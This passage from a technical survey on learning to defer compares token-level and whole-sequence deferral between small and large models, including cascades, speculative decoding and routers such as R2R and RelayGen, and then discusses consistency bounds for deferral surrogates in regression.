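| Best threshold for the whole sequence | 0.4 (3.5) | 6.2 (2.1) |
| Learned, for the whole sequence | −0.1 (3.8) | −0.6 (2.0) |
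| Ideal | 15.5 (1.5) | 100 |

The ideal row assumes the highest possible accuracy however few tokens the system defers, so no real rule could reach it.

On summaries, token-level deferral clearly did best, but a threshold on the predictor's confidence in each token gave 5.5 of the 7.6 points without any learning. The learned rule beat this threshold by about 3.6 standard errors, but only with the recurrent network. The simpler network, at 4.1 per cent, did worse than the threshold.

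Most of the standard deviation of 4.0 in the gain from a single handover seems to come from the random rule in the comparison, so the gain may not be due to chance. Another table in the paper has the same area for the single-handover rule and gives an improvement of 2.5 per cent with a standard deviation of only 0.8. The result is the best from nine sets of allowed handover points, and the other eight gave improvements of between 1 and 1.9 per cent.

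The rules for deferring whole summaries performed close to random, so they are weak baselines. On tours, the learned whole-sequence rule did worse than a simple threshold on the predictor's average confidence, more likely because it was poorly trained than because it deferred whole tours. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) found that learned rules for deferring whole answers can do significantly better than simple averages or sums of token confidence. A stronger whole-summary rule might have narrowed the gap on XSUM.

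Other differences favoured the token-level rule. Its network had three layers of 128 units, while the one-handover rule's had one layer of eight. It was also trained and used only on summaries of fewer than 15 words, while the one-handover rule was trained on summaries of up to 20. Its training loss depended on whether each word occurs in the reference summary, which is nearly what ROUGE-1 measures. For a measure such as factual accuracy, no equally good word-level loss is available.

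On tours, partial deferral needed many allowed handover points to beat deferring whole tours. With five points, the improvement was 6.1 per cent, no better than with the best whole-tour threshold. It was 11.5 per cent with 45 points and 11.0 per cent with all 51.

The number of deferred cities may also be the wrong measure for tours, since Gurobi takes about as long to choose one city as to complete a tour. If a call takes roughly the same time wherever in the tour the handover happens, the system should hand over the whole tour, because an exact solver that has to keep the network's first 20 cities can never find a shorter tour than one that chooses them all.

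### The same comparison measured in time

*Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) measured running time instead of deferred tokens. The small model had 77 million parameters and the large one 800 million. One rule deferred a whole answer when the small model gave it a low probability, and another did the same for single tokens. The table shows how many times faster each system was than the large model alone, at the same quality. CNN/DM is another set of news summaries.

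| System | Translation | XSUM | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer deferral | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Token-level deferral | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| Speculative cascade | 1.85 | 1.18 | 1.89 |

Whole-answer deferral was faster on translation, by 2.46 to 1.46 with a large model of 3 billion parameters. Token-level deferral was faster on CNN/DM. On XSUM, where Rayan and Tewari found their gain, both were slower than using the large model for everything. But when the systems could take no longer than the large model, token-level deferral produced the better text in five of six cases.

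The speculative cascade reduces the overhead of switching between models. The small model drafts five tokens. The large model still has to check every token, but it checks all five in one parallel pass. In the version in the table, the system keeps a drafted token if the large model gives it a probability close to that of the large model's most likely token.

This rule doesn't come from a surrogate loss. For a related rule that compares the two models' highest probabilities, Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the excess loss at each prefix is at most the largest error in the small model's token probabilities plus the largest error in the large model's. If these errors are 0.05 and 0.02, the excess is at most 0.07. A consistent surrogate can bring the excess to zero with enough data, but this bound falls only if the models' probabilities improve.

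### Routers for larger language models

Other systems train a small network, called a router, to choose which model generates each token. Co-LLM, from *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (2024), lets a general model call specialist models partway through an answer. Zheng and colleagues compared Co-LLM and their own system, CITER, with a router that assigns each whole question to one model, measuring resource use by the amount of data transferred from memory. The token-level systems transferred up to 30 per cent less data for the same accuracy.

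Fu and colleagues report a larger gain for R2R, which combines models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They measure compute as the average number of active parameters, in billions, times answer length, in thousands of tokens, and they average accuracy over tests in mathematics, coding and science.

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 42 |
| Large model | 50% | 537 |
| Four whole-question routers | 29–31% | 306–319 |
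| R2R | 46% | 103 |

The whole-question routers are weak here too, doing no better than chance. Giving a random 54 per cent of questions to the large model would cost about 310 and reach about 32 per cent accuracy.

But even a perfect router for whole questions would probably need more computation than R2R to reach the same accuracy. The small model answers only 10 per cent of the questions correctly, so to match R2R's 46 per cent, the large model would have to answer at least another 36 per cent. With answers of average length, the computation would be about $0.36\times537+0.64\times42\approx220$, twice that of R2R. The difference would be smaller if the large model's correct answers were shorter than average. So on long chains of reasoning, the advantage of splitting an answer between the models doesn't depend on comparing it with a poor router, at least when measured by computation.

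The advantage is smaller when measured in time rather than computation. On competition mathematics, R2R reduced computation by a factor of 4.8 compared with the large model but reduced the average time only from 498 to 218 seconds. The whole-question routers took between 332 and 350 seconds. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model keeps only those that fit its own predictions, came closer to R2R at 244 seconds, and in theory it doesn't change the large model's output.

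### The cost of switching

Those times are for one question at a time. With four questions at once, *TokenRouter* measured R2R's original code at 90 tokens per second and the large model alone at 145. Standard software treats a token that returns from the other model as a new request, so it has to find the saved state of the text again. Questions also have to wait for the other model to finish its current batch.

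The *TokenRouter* system keeps the saved state in place and briefly delays questions so that the large model can process several together. This raised R2R's speed to 245 tokens per second. Co-LLM's speed rose from 3.5 to 76, still well below the 135 of its large model alone, although it finished each answer slightly sooner because its answers were shorter. Better software can therefore remove much of the delay caused by switching, but the gain depends on the router and on how often it switches.

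*RelayGen* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) switches less often. The large model writes the reasoning until it produces a phrase, such as "Thus", that usually comes before easy text. The small model then finishes the sentence, and the large model resumes. Once the reasoning is complete, the small model writes the final answer. In a separate test of that last step, 727 of 728 answers stayed the same when a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote them.

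They timed RelayGen and R2R on five mathematics problems, with five runs each:

| System | Tokens from the large model | Speed relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| R2R | 19% | 1.30 |
| RelayGen | 70% | 1.29 |
| Large model with speculative decoding | 100% | 1.79 |
| RelayGen with speculative decoding | 69% | 2.20 |

A curve of loss against deferred tokens would make R2R look far more efficient than RelayGen, although the two took almost the same time. The timings cover only five problems, and speeds varied considerably between them, but they still suggest that the number of deferred tokens is a poor guide to how long it takes to split an answer between models. RelayGen was also more accurate than R2R on the full set of problems, with 68 per cent correct against 63, while the large model got 70.

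### Which rules have a consistency guarantee

Of these token-level rules, only that of Rayan and Tewari comes from a surrogate with a consistency proof.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Consistent surrogate | When the large model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayan and Tewari | Weighted surrogate loss | Yes, if training prefixes come from a fixed source | On deferred tokens |
| Confidence threshold | Small model's top probability | No | On deferred tokens |
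| Speculative cascade | Both models' probabilities | No, but it has an error bound | At every position, several at a time |
| Co-LLM | Likelihood of the training text | No | On deferred tokens |
| CITER | Cross-entropy on labels for the preferred model | No | On deferred tokens |
| R2R | Weighted cross-entropy on labels for harmful differences | No | On deferred tokens |
| RelayGen | Phrases that come before confident text | No | By default, until such a phrase |

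Good labels seem to matter a lot in practice. When Fu and colleagues trained R2R's router to call the large model for every difference between the two models, including harmless ones, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 55 to 40 per cent, even though the router used the large model slightly more. Nobody seems to have compared a router trained on the consistent surrogate with these systems using the same pair of models, so the value of the guarantee for long answers is unknown.

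### When to hand over everything

A simple calculation shows when switching costs outweigh the saving. Suppose the expert would write $m$ of a sequence's $N$ tokens, in $k$ separate stretches, and each handover costs as much as writing $s$ tokens. Partial deferral then costs $ks+m$ and whole deferral costs $s+N$, so partial deferral is cheaper when

$$(k-1)\,s<N-m.$$

For five isolated tokens in a summary of 20, partial deferral costs less than full deferral only if $4s<15$, so each handover must cost less than 3.75 tokens. If the five tokens form one stretch, $k=1$ and partial deferral always costs less. The formula doesn't account for quality, and the text may be better if the expert writes all of it.

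A human expert may have to read the whole input even when the model defers only part of the output. Suppose an editor needs ten minutes to read an article and two minutes to write its summary. Writing only a quarter of the words would save her at most a minute and a half out of twelve. If those words are in five separate places, four extra interruptions of 23 seconds each would cancel the saving. She should write the whole summary, unless the model can identify a short passage she can check without reading the rest of the article.

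Deferring the whole sequence is also better when the expert charges a flat fee, or when the predictor's text would restrict the expert, as with the route solver. With language models, it also lets speculative decoding run without interruption. In tests by Song and colleagues, this made the large model alone faster than R2R, which used both models, so a fair test of partial deferral should also let the expert use speculative decoding when it writes the whole answer.

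## Which consistency guarantees carry over

Most of the guarantees for classification also hold when the output is a number, a class combined with a number, or a sequence, at least if the predictor is fixed. In the table, "proved" means that a published theorem covers the case, and "implied" means that the guarantee follows in a few steps from a published theorem or its proof.

| Guarantee | Regression, joint training | Regression, fixed predictor | Class and number | Whole sequences | Partial sequences |
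|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-consistency | Proved: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Proved: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Proved: Montreuil and colleagues, 2025 | Implied: Montreuil and colleagues, 2026 | Proved for fixed prefixes: Rayan and Tewari |
| $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound | Proved: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Proved: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Proved: Montreuil and colleagues, 2025 | Implied: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Implied for fixed prefixes: Mao and colleagues, 2024 |
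| Realizable consistency | Implied by the proof for a fixed predictor: Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Proved for one expert: Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Implied for one expert: Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Implied for one expert: Mao and colleagues, 2025 | Implied for fixed prefixes: Mao and colleagues, 2025 |
| Finite-sample bound | Proved for rejection: Cheng and colleagues; implied for deferral: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Implied: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Proved for two classes: Montreuil and colleagues, 2025 | Implied: Mao and colleagues, 2024 | Implied for fixed prefixes, otherwise open |

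The last three columns assume a fixed predictor. The joint theorem for regression formally allows any bounded loss, but its surrogate contains the predictor's true loss, and gradient methods can't minimise a class error or ROUGE. Proving a joint guarantee for a trainable surrogate is still an open problem for these outputs.

If the training prefixes come from a fixed source, each token is a separate one-expert deferral problem whose input is the original input plus the prefix. The one-expert theorems then apply to the average token loss. If the rule being trained produces the prefixes, Bayes-consistency fails, as the two-token example showed. One-time deferral avoids this difficulty.

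### From expected costs to class probabilities

All these results rest on the rescaling already mentioned for joint training, which turns the expected costs at one input into class probabilities.

For the patient whose expected loss is 9 with the predictor and whose expected costs are 6 with expert A and 12 with expert B, the two-stage surrogate gives the three options weights of 18, 21 and 15. Dividing each weight by their sum, 54, gives 0.333, 0.389 and 0.278. These can be treated as the probabilities that a patient with this record belongs to the classes "predictor", "expert A" and "expert B" in an imaginary classification problem. The expected surrogate loss is exactly 54 times the expected classification loss in that problem.

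The deferral loss scales in the same way. Choosing the predictor instead of expert A raises the imaginary error rate by $0.389-0.333=0.056$, and $54\times0.056=3$, which is the difference between their costs. With $n$ experts and a total expected cost of $T$, the weights add up to $nT$, so

$$\text{deferral excess at }x = nT\times\text{classification excess at }x.$$

The known bound for ordinary classification now applies. If the excess logistic loss is $t$, the excess classification error is at most $\sqrt{2t}$. If the surrogate excess for this patient is $u$, then $t=u/54$, and the deferral excess is at most $54\sqrt{2u/54}=\sqrt{108u}$. A rule that wrongly chooses the predictor has a deferral excess of 3, so its surrogate excess is at least $9/108\approx 0.083$. Any rule with a smaller surrogate excess must therefore choose expert A.

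The bound for whole populations holds for every distribution, including one in which all patients have the same record, so it also applies to a single patient. Mao and colleagues then average this bound over the real population. The square root is concave, so the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the inequality still holds.

Joint training adds the case where the rule correctly keeps a patient but the predictor's estimate is poor. Since the rule defers to none of the $n$ experts here, the predictor's error has a weight of at least 1, by the earlier argument about the subtracted term, so the surrogate excess is at least as large as the deferral excess. The joint bound is therefore the larger of $t$ and a square root, while the bound for a fixed predictor is just the square root.

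The argument uses only a list of expected costs for each input, so it applies equally to predicting the length of a hospital stay, detecting objects in images and summarizing news. It fails when the choice for one input changes the costs at another, as can happen with mean average precision.

### Bounded losses and large constants

The theorems for regression assume that the predictor's loss and every expert's cost are bounded. Squared loss with Gaussian noise is unbounded. Capping the loss would satisfy the assumption, but it makes the constant in the guarantee large. If patients' stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of three days, a cap of 215 squared days affects only one patient in a million, yet it is 24 times the expected squared error of 9.

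The proof uses the limit only at the end, to replace $nT$ with a number that is the same for every patient. Since $T$ contains expected costs, it is finite under Gaussian noise. For a fixed predictor, Montreuil and colleagues already state their bound in terms of expected costs. They also assume bounded costs, but a finite average would suffice here. In joint training the predictor changes, so one also has to limit its expected loss.

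The constant is a separate difficulty. For the logistic loss without gaps, a surrogate excess of $t$ guarantees a deferral excess of at most $\sqrt{2nBt}$, where $B$ is the sum of the largest possible costs. With two experts and losses of up to 10,000 for all three options, $B$ is 30,000. To guarantee a deferral excess of 1, training must then bring the surrogate to within

$$\frac{1}{2\times2\times30{,}000}\approx 8\times10^{-6}$$

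of its minimum. If all three expected costs are 5,000, the minimum is about 47,500. Single-precision numbers of that size are 0.004 apart, so a program using them couldn't even represent the required difference.

Part of the reason is that an excess of 1 is a very strict target, only one ten-thousandth of the loss range. If we divide all costs by 10,000, a relative deferral excess of $\varepsilon$ requires a relative surrogate excess of $\varepsilon^2/12$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is about $8\times10^{-10}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is about $8\times10^{-6}$, or 0.08 in the original units. The requirement is strict because $\varepsilon$ is squared, and it gets stricter as experts are added. If every option has the same upper limit, the divisor for $n$ experts is $2n(n+1)$, which is 12 for two experts and 220 for ten.

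With $m$ training records, the surrogate excess typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, provided the scores stay bounded. Because of the square, the bound on the deferral excess shrinks only like $m^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many records. The table marks this finite-sample bound as implied for regression. Mao's thesis has a section on learning bounds for deferral in classification but none in its chapter on regression.

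When the task is to predict both a class and a number, Montreuil and colleagues bound how much the deferral loss can differ between the population and the training sample. Because this bounds the deferral loss itself, it doesn't depend on a surrogate, but it also doesn't guarantee that training finds a good rule. The bound multiplies a measure of how well the deferral rules can fit random noise by the sum of the experts' largest regression losses, plus 2. With two experts whose squared errors can each reach 3,600, the multiplier is 7,202. Good average accuracy doesn't reduce the multiplier if an expert can make one very large error.

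The printed bound also contains the term $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. This term is correct for losses of up to 1, but for larger losses it must be multiplied by the largest loss. With $m = 4{,}796$ records and 95 per cent confidence, the term is 0.018 for losses of up to 1 and about 64 for losses of up to 3,600.

### What the bound promises for a limited class

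When the model class is small, the minimizability gap matters more than the constants in the bounds. Suppose again that the predictor for the ward with two-day and eight-day stays can only return a constant, now between 2 and 8, and that deferring always gives a loss of 3. The best system predicts 2 and defers the long stays, so its average loss is 1.5. Some constant is exactly right for each patient considered separately, so the average of the separate minima is zero and the gap for the deferral loss is 1.5.

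The logistic surrogate's minimum is about 7.6 for this class and zero for each patient separately, so its gap is 7.6. The largest squared error is 36 and the deferral cost is 3, which gives $B=39$. Even if training reaches the surrogate's exact minimum, the theorem only guarantees a deferral excess of at most

$$\sqrt{2\times39\times7.6}-1.5\approx22.9.$$

The worst system on this ward predicts 2, keeps the long stays and defers the short ones. Its loss is 19.5, only 18 above the best, so the bound does not rule out any system. However, the system that minimises the surrogate has a loss within 0.003 of the best.

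Experts who see only $x$ are useful only when the predictor's class is limited, and a limited class can have a large gap. The gap can be zero if deferral makes up completely for what the predictor can't do, but that is a special case. The theorem is most informative for experts who know more than $x$, such as a doctor who has spoken to the patient, because they can help even when the classes are unrestricted and the gaps vanish. It may be uninformative for a larger model that reads the same record, and the experts in the regression experiments of Mao and colleagues were all of this kind.

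Mao and colleagues' bounds have the advantage of applying to the hypothesis class in use, whereas Bayes-consistency assumes a class of all functions. A bound too loose to rule anything out, as in the ward example, isn't evidence that the method fails. The theorem has to cover the worst distribution with the given loss range, and the distribution of real patients may be much easier.

They can be easier, for example, when the best option is clearly better than the next. Suppose every patient has the expected costs 9, 6 and 12, so any wrong choice loses at least 3. The inequality from the proof then bounds the deferral excess by $36u$ instead of $\sqrt{108u}$. For an average surrogate excess of 0.001, the bound falls from 0.33 to 0.036. In the example with losses of up to 10,000, if the best option were always better by at least 100, a surrogate excess of about $8\times10^{-4}$ would be enough,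 which is a hundred times the earlier value.

Mao and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2025, for data in which few cases have nearly equal expected costs. The exponent on the surrogate excess in the bound rises from 1/2 to $1/(2-a)$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when close decisions are rarer. If the share of cases with a cost difference below $t$ is proportional to $t$, then $a=0.5$ and the exponent is 2/3. These results improve the rate but don't remove the surrogate's gap. The theorem for joint training, which concerns classification, also requires a class that can match the lowest deferral loss of any system, and the ward doesn't meet this condition.

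### Finding a system with zero loss

Realizable consistency doesn't involve the gap, but it applies only if some system in the class has zero deferral loss. For classification, Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss in 2023 that was realizable-consistent, unlike the cross-entropy loss of 2020, but they couldn't determine whether it was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it was in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for a single expert and a cost equal to the expert's classification error.

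Mao and colleagues (2025) extended joint training with realizable consistency to several experts, again for classification. Their method requires a classification loss that stays at or below 1 as the correct option's probability approaches zero, which excludes cross-entropy. In 2026, *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* proved linear bounds for training several classifiers together with a router, but these bounds compare the result with the best of all functions. None of these theorems covers regression with a jointly trained predictor.

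For one expert, though, the 2025 scaling argument for a fixed predictor carries over almost unchanged. Suppose some pair $(h,r)$ in the class has zero deferral loss. Then whichever of the predictor and the expert answers has zero cost, and multiplying $r(x)$ by increasingly large numbers shrinks the weight on the other's cost toward zero. The surrogate risk therefore approaches zero, provided that $r(x)$ is almost never exactly zero. As before, any pair that brings the surrogate risk to zero also has zero deferral loss.

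The bent curve $y=|x|$ illustrates this. Let the predictor be a straight line again, and let a free expert always answer $-x$, which is right only for negative inputs. The line $h(x)=x$ with the score $r(x)=x$ has zero deferral loss. Its logistic surrogate loss is 0.75, which falls to 0.011 if the score is multiplied by 10 and to 0.00001 if it is multiplied by 100. Two-stage training can't produce this system, because ordinary regression fixes the predictor at the constant 0.5, and the best rule for that predictor still has a loss of 0.030. Realizable consistency for a fixed predictor guarantees a perfect rule only when one exists for that predictor.

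Regression is easier than classification here because the predictor's squared error can stay in the surrogate as it is.

With several experts, cross-entropy can stay well above zero even for a perfect system, as it does for costs of 0, 1 and 1. One can avoid this by putting $1-p_k$ in place of cross-entropy in the joint surrogate, where $p_k$ is the probability that the softmax gives to option $k$. Apart from a term that depends on neither $h$ nor $r$, the surrogate then reduces to

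$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}C_k\,p_k(x),$$

with $C_0=L(h(x),y)$. This is the expected cost if the system picked its options at random with these probabilities. The different weights described earlier for two-stage training and one-time deferral also lead to this formula, because subtracting the same amount from every weight changes the surrogate only by a constant.

The option with the highest score has a probability of at least $1/(n+1)$, so the deferral loss is at most $n+1$ times this sum. Multiplying the best system's scores by a large number also brings the sum as close as one likes to that system's deferral loss. A pair that minimises the surrogate therefore has a deferral loss of at most $n+1$ times the lowest in the class. If the lowest is zero, so is the loss of the minimising pair, which is realizable consistency for any number of experts. The factor also holds for noisy data, without a gap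 or an upper limit on losses, as long as their averages are finite. On the ward it guarantees a loss of at most 3, while the logistic bound allows 24.4. (Deferring every patient also gives 3, so the guarantee is still modest.)

The same factor appears in the 2026 work on adaptive inference, whose single-stage surrogate also multiplies each model's loss by the router's probability for that model. With $K$ classes and $n+1$ models, its bound multiplies the surrogate excess by $(n+1)(K-1)$, which is 27 for three models and ten classes. The factor $K-1$ comes from the hinge loss that replaces the classification error, so regression doesn't need it.

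However, this surrogate is harder to minimise. Suppose the predictor's loss is 9 and a single expert's cost is 6, but the rule gives the predictor a probability of 0.999. The gradient on the expert's score then has magnitude 0.003, compared with about 9 for the cross-entropy surrogate, so a confident mistake takes a long time to correct. Joint training also weights the predictor's error by $p_0$, which approaches zero if the rule starts to defer everything. Cheng and colleagues introduced Slow-Start to address this failure.

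The evidence from classification is mildly reassuring. Mao and colleagues tested two one-expert losses on three data sets, one built from $1-p$ and the other from a function between $1-p$ and the logarithm. Their accuracies were, respectively, 91.97 and 92.20 per cent on hate speech, 66.83 and 66.17 on predicting reoffending, and 96.57 and 96.80 on small images. None of these differences exceeds the larger of the two methods' standard deviations. The 2020 cross-entropy loss, which isn't realizable-consistent, was less than one percentage point behind the better of the two on every set. On synthetic data that a linear system can solve perfectly, the losses with realizable consistency outperformed those without it.

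Real regression data will almost never allow zero loss. For noisy data, the more relevant guarantee is that the loss is at most $n+1$ times the lowest in the class. That factor is 2 with one expert and 4 with three, which is too loose to choose between the methods compared so far. On Concrete with one expert, for example, the errors of joint and two-stage training differed by only 10 per cent.
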